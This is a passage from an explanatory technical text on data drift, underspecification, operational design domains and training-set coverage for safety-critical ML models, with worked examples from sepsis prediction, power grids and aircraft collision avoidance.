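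Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees, and hospitals train it on their own patients. Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated both versions on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. On only the predictions made before clinicians acted, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. False alarms remain common. At the threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

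*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version's inputs still include the medicines patients receive. Across 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Boston, the model's AUC was 0.89 by the consensus definition of sepsis. Excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUC, but excluding those made after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. A model can therefore include treatment data and still be useful before treatment starts. Epic changed the type of model, the training data and the label together, so comparing the two versions does not show which changes fixed the old version's problems.

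The label still depends on what clinicians do. Both 2026 studies apply the consensus definition in a way that requires certain orders for a suspected infection, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out sepsis patients whom nobody treated. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which can cause the patient to be recorded as a case and make the alert look correct. The team thinks this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but the effect was probably small because the hospitals' sepsis rates did not change after they introduced the model. Dutta and colleagues avoided this effect by hiding the scores from clinicians.

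As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version of Epic's model, and 95 used the second. An alarm that gives poor early warning may still be useful. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, says that emergency patients whose clinicians saw the model's alerts received antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. The alerts may have prompted busy staff to act on something they already half suspected.

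### Fields that change their meaning

A database field can keep its name while its content changes. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0. The zero means that nobody measured the rate or that somebody assumed it was normal, and no patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues discovered this because the model's curve for heart rate had an odd shape. If a hospital used this model after installing monitors that record every patient's heart rate, most patients would have rates, such as 75, that never appear in the training data.

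The meaning of a household electricity meter's reading can change in a similar way. *Behind-the-Meter Photovoltaic Visibility from Net Smart Meters* (2026) defines a net meter's reading as *n* = *c* − *g*, where *c* is the household's consumption and *g* is its solar generation. If a household uses 2 kW at noon, its meter reads 2 kW. After it installs panels that generate 3 kW, the meter reads −1 kW, although the household is running the same appliances. A utility that treats the reading as consumption will conclude that the household has almost stopped using electricity at midday. The paper trains a model to recover *g* from the reading, the sunlight and the temperature. It tests the model separately on later months and on households it was not trained on, since a method that works for known customers may fail for new ones.

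The same mistake can happen with many industrial sensors. Some pressure sensors measure absolute pressure and read about 1 bar in open air, while gauge sensors read 0 there. If a technician replaces an absolute sensor with a gauge sensor, the reading for a pipe at a steady 3 bar absolute will drop to 2 bar. A model that detects leaks may then raise a false alarm. The error is more serious for a model that warns of excessive pressure, because the warning will now come only when the pressure is 1 bar higher than before.

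A measurement can change in meaning even when it is taken the same way. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that alerts from Epic's sepsis model jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Covid-19 can cause fever and fast breathing, so these signs may have become weaker evidence of other infections. But the hospitals had also cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were probably sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

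### Why the test score looks fine

Test examples usually share the flaws of the training records because they come from the same source. Asthmatic patients in the pneumonia test set had also gone to intensive care, so a model that gave them a low risk scored better than one that did not. If a pump crew orders bearings after the diagnosis, it does so in the test months too, so a model that relies on those orders can still score well. Fixing such a flaw may therefore lower the model's test score.

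A test can also fail to distinguish a sound model from a faulty one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good test scores that behave differently in use. The solar example has two such models:

- A: demand = consumption − 200 × yield
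- B: demand = consumption − capacity × yield

While 200 MW of panels are installed, A and B give the same forecast in every hour, so testing them on records from that period can't show which is better. With 1,000 MW installed, their forecasts differ by 480 MW on a clear day. An engineer who knows how solar panels work would choose B without looking at the scores.

The two identical thermometers from the lasso example have the same problem. If the first one drifts upwards by 4 °C, the forecast rises by 2 units if its coefficient is 0.5, by 1 unit if it is 0.25, and not at all if it is 0. The developer can measure this effect before launch by adding 4 °C to that thermometer's column in the test data and running the model again.

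To expose the other faults, someone has to suspect them first, and the developer then needs test data that do not share them. A solar model could be trained on early years and tested on a later one with more panels. Kamran and colleagues got a more accurate estimate of the sepsis model's performance by discarding every prediction that came after a clinician had acted. A utility could likewise discard every pump warning that came after the crew opened a work order.

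### What an expert reviewer would notice

A domain expert would probably catch faults that are visible in a list of the inputs. A control-room operator who has watched midday demand fall year after year will ask why solar capacity is missing. A nurse knows that antibiotics follow a suspicion of infection, and a mechanic knows when crews order bearings. These experts can object only if they see the list, which a vendor may not want to share.

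Faults inside the fitted model are harder to find. The doctors explained the asthma rule because one method had printed it in words. Nobody on the original project recognised the chronic lung disease and chest pain patterns, which Caruana and colleagues found only when they plotted the curves some twenty years later. Caruana (2017), in the talk *Transparent ML*, described data as much too difficult to understand fully. Having more variables makes this harder. His team trained a model of hospital readmissions on 3,956 variables and looked at its predictions for three patients instead of trying to examine the whole model.

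Experts can also offer plausible explanations for patterns that may not be real. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may account for the first jump, through changes in activity or health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. But the jump at 86 may be an artifact of the model, and they propose training on another sample to see whether it persists. An engineer could easily come up with a reason for a strange curve for a pump too, and a reviewer should want a similar check before accepting it.

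Finding leakage between training and test data is mainly the data scientist's job, since a mechanic would not normally look at how the rows were split. The mechanic can still help by identifying which alarms and work orders belong to the same breakdown.

An expert review before launch can't catch a sensor replacement that happens six months later. The technician who replaces the sensor may not know that a model uses its readings, and the model will keep making forecasts from them. The maintenance procedure for that sensor has to name the person who looks after the model.

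## Stating the conditions a model must handle

In the rooftop solar example, nobody had written down how much solar capacity the model could handle. That limit belongs in the model's operational design domain (ODD), the formal statement of the conditions the model has to handle. Engineers first used ODDs for self-driving cars, to specify conditions such as weather, location and time of day. The aviation, railway and shipping industries have since adopted them. A developer can use an ODD to decide which records to collect, and an operator can use it to decide when to stop trusting the model.

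*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an operational design domain (ODD) into a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy lists the parameters, such as an aircraft's altitude, and their ranges. The ontology describes how the parameters depend on each other. For example, a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn.

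### Ranges and relations

An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of speeds and altitudes at which it can safely fly. Lift is proportional to the density of the air times the square of the speed. At 40,000 ft, the air is about a quarter as dense as at sea level, so an aircraft has to fly twice as fast to get the same lift. If an invented jet stalls below 120 knots at sea level, its minimum speed at any altitude is

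v_min = 120 / √(air density / sea-level density),

which gives about 240 knots at 40,000 ft. Suppose its top speed also rises, from 300 knots at sea level to 480 knots, because thin air puts less pressure on the airframe.

An ODD with separate ranges would allow altitudes from 0 to 40,000 ft and speeds from 120 to 480 knots. Flying at 150 knots at 40,000 ft passes both checks, but the jet would stall. The safe speed band is 180 knots wide at sea level and 240 knots wide at 40,000 ft. If both speed limits rise roughly in a straight line with altitude, the band averages 210 of the 360 knots allowed, so about 42% of the permitted combinations are outside the flight envelope. If a developer covered the ranges evenly with simulated examples, the same share of the examples would show conditions that the pilot must avoid.

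In demand forecasting, an engineer more often needs to make sure that a combination of conditions is included. Before Winter Storm Elliott, an engineer who specified separate ranges for temperature and type of day would probably have found both well covered in PJM's records. Only specifying the two together would have revealed the gap.

### How experts write an ODD

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set objectives for machine learning developers in a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, but did not prescribe methods for meeting them. Level 1 systems assist people, and level 2 systems work with them as a team. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain, and those for the part that contains the model the operational design domain (ODD).

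*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap with a procedure from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The developers first describe who will use the system and how, including scenarios where the system is outside its intended conditions. They use this description to list the conditions for the whole system in a table, marking each as included or excluded. They then break the system down into functions and identify those that a model will perform.

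For each model, the developers go back through the system's conditions and keep those that affect the model. They convert these into quantities the model can detect, add the properties of its sensors, and check standards and existing datasets for anything missing. Domain experts then review the result for correctness and completeness. The developers choose the model's inputs only after this review.

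Werner and colleagues tried the procedure on an experimental system that warns pilots of collisions. Neural networks in the system recommend when to climb, descend or turn. The table shows part of the ODD for the network that gives vertical advice.

| Parameter | Permitted value | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of the other aircraft | Airplane | Helicopters move differently |
| Vertical speed of each aircraft | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | Determines how quickly they approach each other |
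| Difference in altitude | −10,000 to 10,000 ft | Replaces the absolute altitude of each aircraft |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | 0 to 60 s | Limits how far ahead the advice looks |
| Climb or descent the pilot's own aircraft can achieve | At least 2,000 ft/min | The aircraft has to be able to follow the advice |
| Pilot's reaction time | 0 s | Delays the manoeuvre |
| GPS error | None | Distorts the measured positions |

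The altitude difference is an example of converting a condition. Absolute altitude matters for the whole system, which operates between 10,000 and 66,000 ft, but the network needs only the vertical distance between the aircraft. If one climbs at 5,000 ft/min while the other descends at the same rate, the gap changes by 10,000 ft over the network's 60-second look-ahead, so a larger gap cannot close in that time.

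A pilot would probably object to the reaction time of zero. At the maximum closing speed, the gap shrinks by 167 ft every second, so a pilot who takes five seconds to respond loses more than 800 ft. Werner and colleagues took the zero value from earlier research. A reviewer can at least notice this assumption in the table, but would have to look for it inside a simulator.

Experts can differ greatly in which parameters they list. MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning for aviation, had already written an ODD for a similar collision-avoidance network. It has six parameters, while the ODD that Werner and colleagues wrote for their network's horizontal advice has 16. MLEAP's list omits how sharply the pilot's own aircraft can turn, which affects what advice is safe. It also does not restrict the type of aircraft, so a developer could include helicopters in the training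 data without violating any stated condition.

Werner and colleagues also criticise the MLEAP list for having no units, but then give its speeds in feet per minute. That would make the upper limit of 1,200 only 12 knots, far too slow for an airplane to fly. The intended unit must be feet per second, which makes the limit about 710 knots. An expert reviewer could quickly catch this mistake, but software that only checks whether a unit is present would miss it.

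The main weakness of the DLR table is that it cannot express relations between parameters. Its rules permit every combination of the included values. The ODD for the whole system allows airspeeds from 0 to 600 knots and altitudes up to 66,000 ft, so it includes an airplane at 66,000 ft with zero airspeed. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the format cannot express such relations or conditions that involve time. A plant engineer would need both, for example to state that a hot motor must not restart within ten minutes of stopping. Until the format improves, the engineer can add the relations below the table as formulas or plain sentences.

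The team judged that its procedure fully met eight of the 11 requirements they took from EASA's objectives and partly met the other three. This was an exercise on paper, in a field where existing standards already specify many of the conditions. A water utility writing an ODD for a pump model may have fewer standards to start from and would depend more on its own staff.

### From the ODD to the training records

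According to Werner and colleagues, EASA wants developers to use the ODD to guide how they select, collect and prepare data. Developers can use its ranges to identify which values to look for and its relations to identify which combinations to look for. The ODD can also contain parameters that are not inputs to the model. For example, a network that finds runways in camera images may receive no weather reading, but its training images still have to include rain and fog if the ODD includes them.

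AMLAS, a University of York method for showing that a machine-learning component is safe enough to use, has developers set requirements for four properties of their data. The table gives examples for a winter demand model in a region with many heat pumps.

| Property | Question for the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the records come from conditions like those in the ODD? | Leave out years when most homes still had gas heating |
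| Completeness | Do they include every part of the ODD? | Find freezing holidays, as well as freezing working days and mild holidays |
| Accuracy | Are the measurements and labels correct? | Correct the demand figures for days when the control room cut off customers |
| Balance | Are there enough examples of each condition? | Give deep cold more weight than its few days a year would provide |

EASA's concept paper also covers representativeness, which can conflict with balance. If deep cold occurs on three days a year, it makes up 0.8% of a representative dataset, which may be too little for the model to learn from. Raising its share to 10% gives the model more training on cold days, but the average error on that dataset no longer indicates the average error in operation. A developer can train on the balanced set, test on a representative one, and report the error on cold days separately.

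Werner and colleagues add a column to the ODD for how often each value should occur. They say that specifying a distribution for turning ability would prevent a training set made up mostly of straight flight. However, they left the column blank for turning ability and every other parameter that can take more than one value, because the distributions depend on data they had not yet collected. If a developer fills in the column only after collecting the data, it only describes that data and cannot show that sharp turns are missing. An air traffic controller or a fleet's flight records could provide a first estimate before collection begins.

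### The state of the European rules

EASA's concept paper helps developers prepare for approval, but it is not binding. In November 2025, the agency followed it with NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at a flight school lists the operational domain among the proposal's main subjects.

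Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The agency plans a second proposal that will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. A draft third issue of the concept paper came out in June and covers more AI techniques, as well as systems that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August. A developer writing an ODD in autumn 2026 therefore has detailed drafts to work from, but the final requirements could still change.

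### Deriving the domain from records

Christensen and colleagues, who are also at DLR and include several of the same researchers, start from the records instead. They treat each recorded condition as evidence that similar conditions belong in the domain. Every record *xᵢ* gives a nearby condition *x* a score between 0 and 1, called its affinity, which follows a bell-shaped Gaussian curve. With one parameter and a curve of width *wᵢ*, the affinity is

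aᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2wᵢ²).

The scores from all *n* records combine as

a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − aₙ(x)),

and *x* is inside the domain if *a(x)* reaches a chosen threshold. The formula is the same as for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens, so several moderately close records can together bring a condition inside.

Suppose a demand model has only two records, from days at 0 °C and 10 °C, and both curves have a width of 5 °C.

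| Temperature | Affinity from the 0 °C record | Affinity from the 10 °C record | Combined affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1 − 0.393 × 0.393 = 0.845 |
| −5 °C | 0.607 | 0.011 | 1 − 0.393 × 0.989 = 0.611 |
| −15 °C | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.011 |

A day at 5 °C and a day at −5 °C are both 5 °C from the nearest record, but with a threshold of 0.7 only the day at 5 °C is inside the domain, because it has a record on each side. At −15 °C the score is almost zero, so the operator would get a warning that the forecast is an extrapolation.

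The paper's rule sets the widths from the gaps between neighbouring records, which gives 5.05 °C for these two records. In a larger dataset, records far from their neighbours get narrower curves, so a single stray reading adds little to the domain. The developer first removes repeated readings, because a plant that logs the same steady state every second would otherwise have many gaps of zero, which would narrow all the curves. The developer has to know the resolution of each instrument to tell a repeated reading from a new one.

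To choose the threshold, the developer sets aside some valid records and scores them. With 99 such records and a 10% limit on wrongly excluded conditions, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A future record then has at most a 10% chance of falling below it, if it comes from the same mix of conditions as the records set aside. This guarantee does not limit how many unsuitable conditions the method lets in. If the developer also supplies examples of forbidden conditions, the method narrows the curves that contribute most to their scores until every example scores below a set limit.

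### Tests on artificial shapes and aircraft

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true boundaries they knew. They compared it with the convex hull, the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. They scored each estimate by dividing the area it shared with the true domain by the total area the two covered together, so a perfect match scores 1. With 1,000 points and a threshold of 0.5, the kernel method scored 0.775 on a banana-shaped domain, and the hull scored 0.338. On two separate discs, the kernel method scored 0.855 and the hull 0.488. The hull wrongly includes the space inside the banana's curve and the gap between the discs, and it would also include a forbidden region between two safe ways of running a plant.

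Established statistical methods can also follow such shapes. A Gaussian mixture, which describes the data with a few broad bell curves, was better than the kernel method at ranking valid points above invalid ones in all five test domains. Christensen and colleagues argue that their method suits certification because its results don't depend on the order of the records and its scores stay between 0 and 1. They do not claim that it is more accurate.

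The threshold matters more as the number of parameters grows. In a test with five parameters, the method accepted 86% of the points outside the true domain at a threshold of 0.5. A score above 0.5 was therefore weak evidence that a point was inside the domain, though an engineer might reasonably read it as "probably inside". With thresholds set from held-out records, the method rejected between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points in tests on three domains, including the one with five parameters.

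The aviation test used the two kinds of collision-avoidance network from the DLR procedure. The records contained 622,110 conditions for vertical advice and 385,925 for horizontal advice. Christensen and colleagues compared the resulting domains with ODDs that earlier researchers had written as ranges. More than 99% of the test conditions the method accepted were inside those ODDs. But with a 10% limit on wrongly excluded records, it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for vertical advice and 46% for horizontal advice. The limit applies to conditions like those in the records, and the records did not cover large parts of the written ODDs.

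In a separate test, the team removed thousands of records from a corner of the vertical domain where the aircraft are within 300 ft of each other in altitude and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of new points from this corner. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once the team supplied the removed records as forbidden examples. The kernel method is clearly good at excluding a region that someone has identified. But pilots and engineers have to decide whether a collision-avoidance system should work in that corner, since the original records included it.

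### Using each to check the other

Christensen and colleagues present their method as a support for experts, and they say that a derived domain shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If a pump ran for months with a clogged filter, the records make that condition look normal. A derived domain can also exclude a safe condition because it has not happened yet. Christensen and colleagues did not test how well the method works when records are mislabelled or when conditions change after development.

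The MLEAP experts' list omitted parameters that Werner and colleagues considered necessary, and the DLR experts' table allows impossible combinations. Both faults become more likely as systems grow more complex, since even ten parameters form 45 pairs that might interact.

The two approaches fail for different enough reasons to be worth comparing. One way to compare them is to look for records outside the written ODD. Each such record is either a faulty reading or evidence that the experts set a range too narrowly. For example, an engineer in South Australia might once have set the minimum demand at zero, and the reading of −209 MW in October 2024 would have shown that this limit was too high.

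The developer can then generate conditions from the written ODD, list those with low affinity, and ask an expert which are possible. The motionless airplane at 66,000 ft is impossible, so the ODD needs another relation between speed and altitude. A freezing holiday weekend is possible but missing from the records, so the developer must get more data or warn the control room. The 41% of the vertical ODD that the kernel method failed to recognise probably contains both kinds of condition, and the affinity score alone can't distinguish them.

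Experts should also review the conditions that the records do support and mark any in which the model should not be used. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking developers early on, "What should the system not be used for?" Developers cannot get the answer from a log of past operation, because the log includes operation during faults and outside the rules. Once an expert has marked such records, the kernel method can use them as forbidden examples.

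These comparisons work only for parameters that someone has chosen to record. If the developer of the solar forecast gave the kernel method only temperature, cloud and time of day, a clear spring noon with 1,000 MW of panels would look like one with 200 MW and get a high score. If the data also included solar capacity, the 1,000 MW noon would be far from every record. But the developer would first have to know that capacity matters, and if the written ODD also omits it, the ODD and the data will match and both be wrong. A review by someone from another department, such as the team that registers new solar panels, is more likely to reveal the omission than another comparison between the same two lists.

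Werner and colleagues found it unclear whether EASA's 2024 guidance allows developers to derive an ODD from data, and they started from the system's requirements instead. That order seems sensible for infrastructure too. If engineers first see an ODD derived from data, they may accept its boundaries as the plant's real limits, even though some only reflect how recent crews preferred to run it.

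## Measuring whether a training set covers those conditions

Once experts have written an ODD, a developer can measure how much of it the training records include. Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains examples from every part of the ODD. Representativeness is the extent to which conditions appear in the dataset as often as they occur in operation, and a dataset can have either property without the other.

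Suppose storms hit a region's grid for 22 hours a year. Three full years of hourly records are representative, but only 66 of their 26,280 hours are storm hours, perhaps from two or three storms. A set of 750 ordinary hours and 250 storm hours, collected over many winters, is unrepresentative but covers storms much better. If a model's average error is 2% in ordinary hours and 12% in storms, it averages 2.03% on the three full years and 4.5% on the smaller set, so someone who saw only the first average would miss the large error in storms.

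*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) found that a model predicting whether criminals reoffend could have acceptable results on a random test set but do badly on minority groups. Adding records from those groups improved the model.

### Bins and their combinations

The simplest way to measure coverage is to divide each variable into ranges, or bins, and calculate the share of bins that contain at least one record. Six variables with four bins each give 24 bins, and a few years of grid records will probably fill them all. But this method treats each variable separately, so it can't show whether the data include combinations of conditions, such as the freezing temperatures on a holiday weekend during Winter Storm Elliott.

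Checking every full combination would catch a missing one, but six variables with four ranges each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. A year of hourly records has 8,760 rows, an average of about two per combination, and the weather does not distribute them evenly. Ten variables give over a million combinations, and recording one hour of each would take about 120 years even if none repeated.

A compromise is to check combinations of only a few variables at a time. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, a presentation by researchers including Kuhn and Kacker of the US standards institute NIST, defines total *t*-way coverage as the share of valid combinations of *t* variables' values that appear in a set. For pairs, *t* is 2. Six variables form 15 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations:

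15 × 16 = 240 pairwise combinations.

Six variables with four possible values each produce 240 pairs of values to cover. Each record contains 15 of these pairs, so about 20 well-chosen records could cover all 240. For combinations of three variables, there are 20 sets of variables with 64 combinations of values each, or 1,280 combinations to cover.

The idea comes from software testing. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) reports that interactions among a few components cause nearly all software failures. That finding concerns programs written by people. A trained model can also fail because its labels are noisy or its records few, so the finding is weak support for checking only pairs of conditions. For example, a grid with a lot of wind and solar power is under the most strain in hours that are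 cold, calm and dark. Its records could have full pairwise coverage, with cold calm hours, calm dark hours and cold dark hours, but include no hour that was all three.

The result also depends on where the bins begin and end. Software often sets the edges so that each bin holds a quarter of the records. No bin can then be empty, so the one-variable check gives 100% for any dataset. An engineer can instead set the edges from the physics, for example at the temperature where heat pumps switch on their resistance heaters.

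### Comparing the training set with another dataset

Experts may not be able to list every valid combination. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure that compares two datasets directly:

share missing = (combinations in the new data but not in the training data) / (combinations in the new data).

If last winter's records contain 200 pairwise combinations and the training set lacks 10 of them, the share missing is 5%. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) reports that, when this measure was used to analyse a model's failures, the dataset with greater coverage gave the better model.

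Cody and colleagues tested the measure on images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on images rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four variables: the digit, whether its shape is closed, how dark the image is, and which of 25 regions a second network assigned it to based on its appearance. An image counts as covered if each of the six pairs of its variables' values appears in the training data.

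| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Share of combinations missing from training | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the uncovered images were clearly harder, so the measure is useful for picking difficult test cases. It was much less useful as a warning about a whole dataset, because the share missing from the training set stayed between 5% and 10% at all six angles while accuracy fell sharply. The reverse measure, the share of training combinations absent from the rotated images, did rise steadily as accuracy fell, but a utility worried about unfamiliar conditions would be unlikely to look at it.

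Cody and colleagues say their results refute earlier critics' claim that coverage is unrelated to a model's errors on natural inputs. That seems fair for their experiment, though it used one set of images and one artificial change. Their measure also requires the correct digit for each image. A grid operator could use a similar measure to find uncovered days in the past, when demand is known, but would have to leave demand out when checking tomorrow, because it isn't known yet.

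### Listing the gaps

Asudeh and colleagues list uncovered patterns to show what is missing, which a percentage does not do. A pattern fixes the values of some variables and leaves the others open, as in "freezing holiday, at any hour and in any wind." It is uncovered if fewer than a chosen number of records match it.

Six variables with four values each form 5⁶ = 15,625 patterns, because each variable can take one of its values or stay open. If a training set does not cover freezing holidays, it also does not cover the 624 narrower patterns they include, such as freezing holidays with strong wind or freezing holidays at night. The method reports only the broadest of these patterns, so an engineer reads one line instead of 625.

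Asudeh and colleagues prove that the number of broadest gaps can still grow exponentially with the number of variables, so no algorithm can always list them quickly. Finding the smallest set of new records that would close the gaps is also too hard to do exactly at scale, but they give a fast approximation that uses the fact that one record can help with several gaps. For instance, an hour from a calm, freezing holiday counts towards both "freezing holiday" and "calm holiday".

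The method needs a domain expert to choose the variables, rule out unrealistic combinations and decide which gaps are worth closing. Someone also has to set the required number of records. Asudeh and colleagues suggest about 30, based on a rule of thumb from survey research, and report that their experiments support this number. But 30 readings taken five minutes apart can all come from two and a half hours of a single storm. For grid data, counting storms makes more sense than counting rows, though there may be no utility with records of 30 severe storms.

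### What 300 tests can show

Coverage of the test set raises a further question, which is how much a bin full of successful tests proves. Suppose a model passes 300 independent tests in one bin, drawn in the same way as conditions arise there. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

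With only 30 tests, the bound is 9.5%. A single failure among the 300 raises it from 1% to about 1.6%.

Testing each of the 4,096 full combinations 300 times would take more than 1.2 million tests. A balanced set of 4,800 tests is enough to cover each of the 240 pairwise combinations 300 times, because every test counts towards 15 of them. However, each pairwise bin mixes many conditions, so a bin can pass even if a third condition always makes the model fail. If that condition is present in one hour in 200 within the bin, the bin's failure rate is 0.5%, which is low enough to pass.

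The calculation assumes that results are independent, which is false for neighbouring readings from the same storm. Records used in training do not count, because the model may have memorised them. For a forecast, someone must first define failure. A control-room operator could define it as an error larger than the reserves can absorb.

### Hulls, densities and distances

Other measures, such as the convex hull, work without bins. The hull is the rubber-band region from the tests on artificial shapes, and it includes any gaps between the records. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison in which Hirschle and colleagues found that the hull has a clear boundary but ignores how densely the records fill it, and becomes impractical with many variables.

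When there are many variables, the hull also leaves out ordinary conditions. With 999 records, a new value of one variable has a 2 in 1,000 chance of falling outside the recorded range. With 100 unrelated variables, the chance that at least one falls outside its range is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. At least 18% of ordinary new records would therefore be outside the hull.

Another option is to draw a sphere around each record and treat everything inside the spheres as covered. The result depends heavily on the radius, and the total can exceed 100% because overlapping areas are counted more than once. For example, an ODD might run from −10 to 10 °C, with five records at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C. With a radius of 3 °C, each record covers 6 °C, so the five add up to 30 °C, or 150% of the range. Together they cover only −3 to 7 °C, which is half the range.

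Hirschle and colleagues prefer kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each record and adds the bumps up. Low values reveal thinly covered regions, including ones inside the hull. However, the density reflects a region's share of the dataset rather than its number of records. A dataset with five storm hours in 100 has a storm region ten times denser than one with 50 in 10,000, even though it has a tenth of the storm hours to learn from. Multiplying the density by the total number of records corrects this.

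The area of applicability, which Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma developed for environmental maps, uses the distance from a new condition to the nearest training record. It first puts the variables on a common scale and weights each by its importance in the fitted model. Suppose temperature has a weight of 3 and wind speed a weight of 1, and tomorrow differs from the nearest record by one standard deviation in both. The distance is

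√(3² + 1²) = 3.2.

Dividing that distance by the average distance between training records, say 4, gives an index of 0.8. The developer calculates the same index for each training record, comparing it only with records from other parts of the data, and uses the results to set a limit. When a new record's index is above the limit, the error measured in testing is no longer a guide to the error in use.

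Weights taken from the fitted model can hide a gap in the training data. In the rooftop solar example, capacity stayed at 200 MW throughout the training records, so the model could not have learned that capacity matters. The weight on capacity would be zero, and a day with 1,000 MW of panels would appear similar to the training records. An engineer can set the weight by hand, but must then also choose a scale for capacity, because its standard deviation in the records is zero and can't be used as the scale.

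### A coverage check for a collision-avoidance system

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, where the researchers behind the kernel method also work, turned bin counting into a full procedure. They tried it on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close.

The procedure starts by grouping related parameters to shorten the list. For example, the type and intensity of precipitation could become one parameter. The developer has to check that the grouping hides nothing important. On a power grid, a line engineer would worry about grouping freezing rain with light snow, because ice brings lines down. VerticalCAS has only five variables, so the team skipped this step.

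The next step is dependency analysis, which separates physical relations from those that analysts must estimate from data. Analysts can drop a combination from the list if a physical relation shows that it is impossible or harmless. Estimated relations can show only that a combination is improbable, so they shorten the list only if the certification authority agrees to leave out improbable combinations.

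The team found two physical relations and turned them into constraints. One concerns the altitude difference between the aircraft. In the recorded scenarios the other aircraft flies level, and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft/min, or 53.3 ft/s. The team counts a vertical gap of 100 ft or less as a near-collision. With τ seconds left until the closest approach, the largest gap that can still end in one is

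h_max = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × τ).

With ten seconds left, the limit is 633 ft, so the check can ignore larger gaps. The limit reaches 1,500 ft, the edge of the ODD, when about 26 seconds are left. The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

The last choice before counting is the size of the bins. The procedure calls for narrower bins where a small change has a larger effect on safety, which has to be determined by experts or through simulations. The demonstration used constant bin widths of 30 ft for altitude, 200 ft/min for vertical speed and one second for time. It also reduced two variables to a single bin each.

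| Variable | Range | Bins in the full space | Bins in the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine kinds | 9 | 1 |
| All combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

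The two constraints cut the 192,000 combinations by 60.2%, to 76,416. The altitude limit removes about a fifth of the original combinations, and the rule about aircraft moving apart then halves the rest.

A combination counts as covered if at least one recorded point lies in it. The coverage ratio is

covered combinations / all combinations left after the constraints,

and the procedure requires it to be exactly 1. The team's data came from its earlier studies and had 1.97 million rows. These rows filled only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, so each filled combination contained about 305 rows on average. Just 2,001 of the filled combinations satisfied the constraints, which gives a coverage of 2.62%. Before the constraints it was 3.36%. The ratio fell because more than two-thirds of the filled combinations were among those that the constraints removed, but the list of missing combinations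 became much shorter, at 74,415 instead of 185,545. The developer can turn each missing combination into a new scenario, run it and count again.

Such low coverage is unsurprising, since nobody had designed the earlier scenarios to fill the space, but it shows that the number of rows is a poor measure of coverage.

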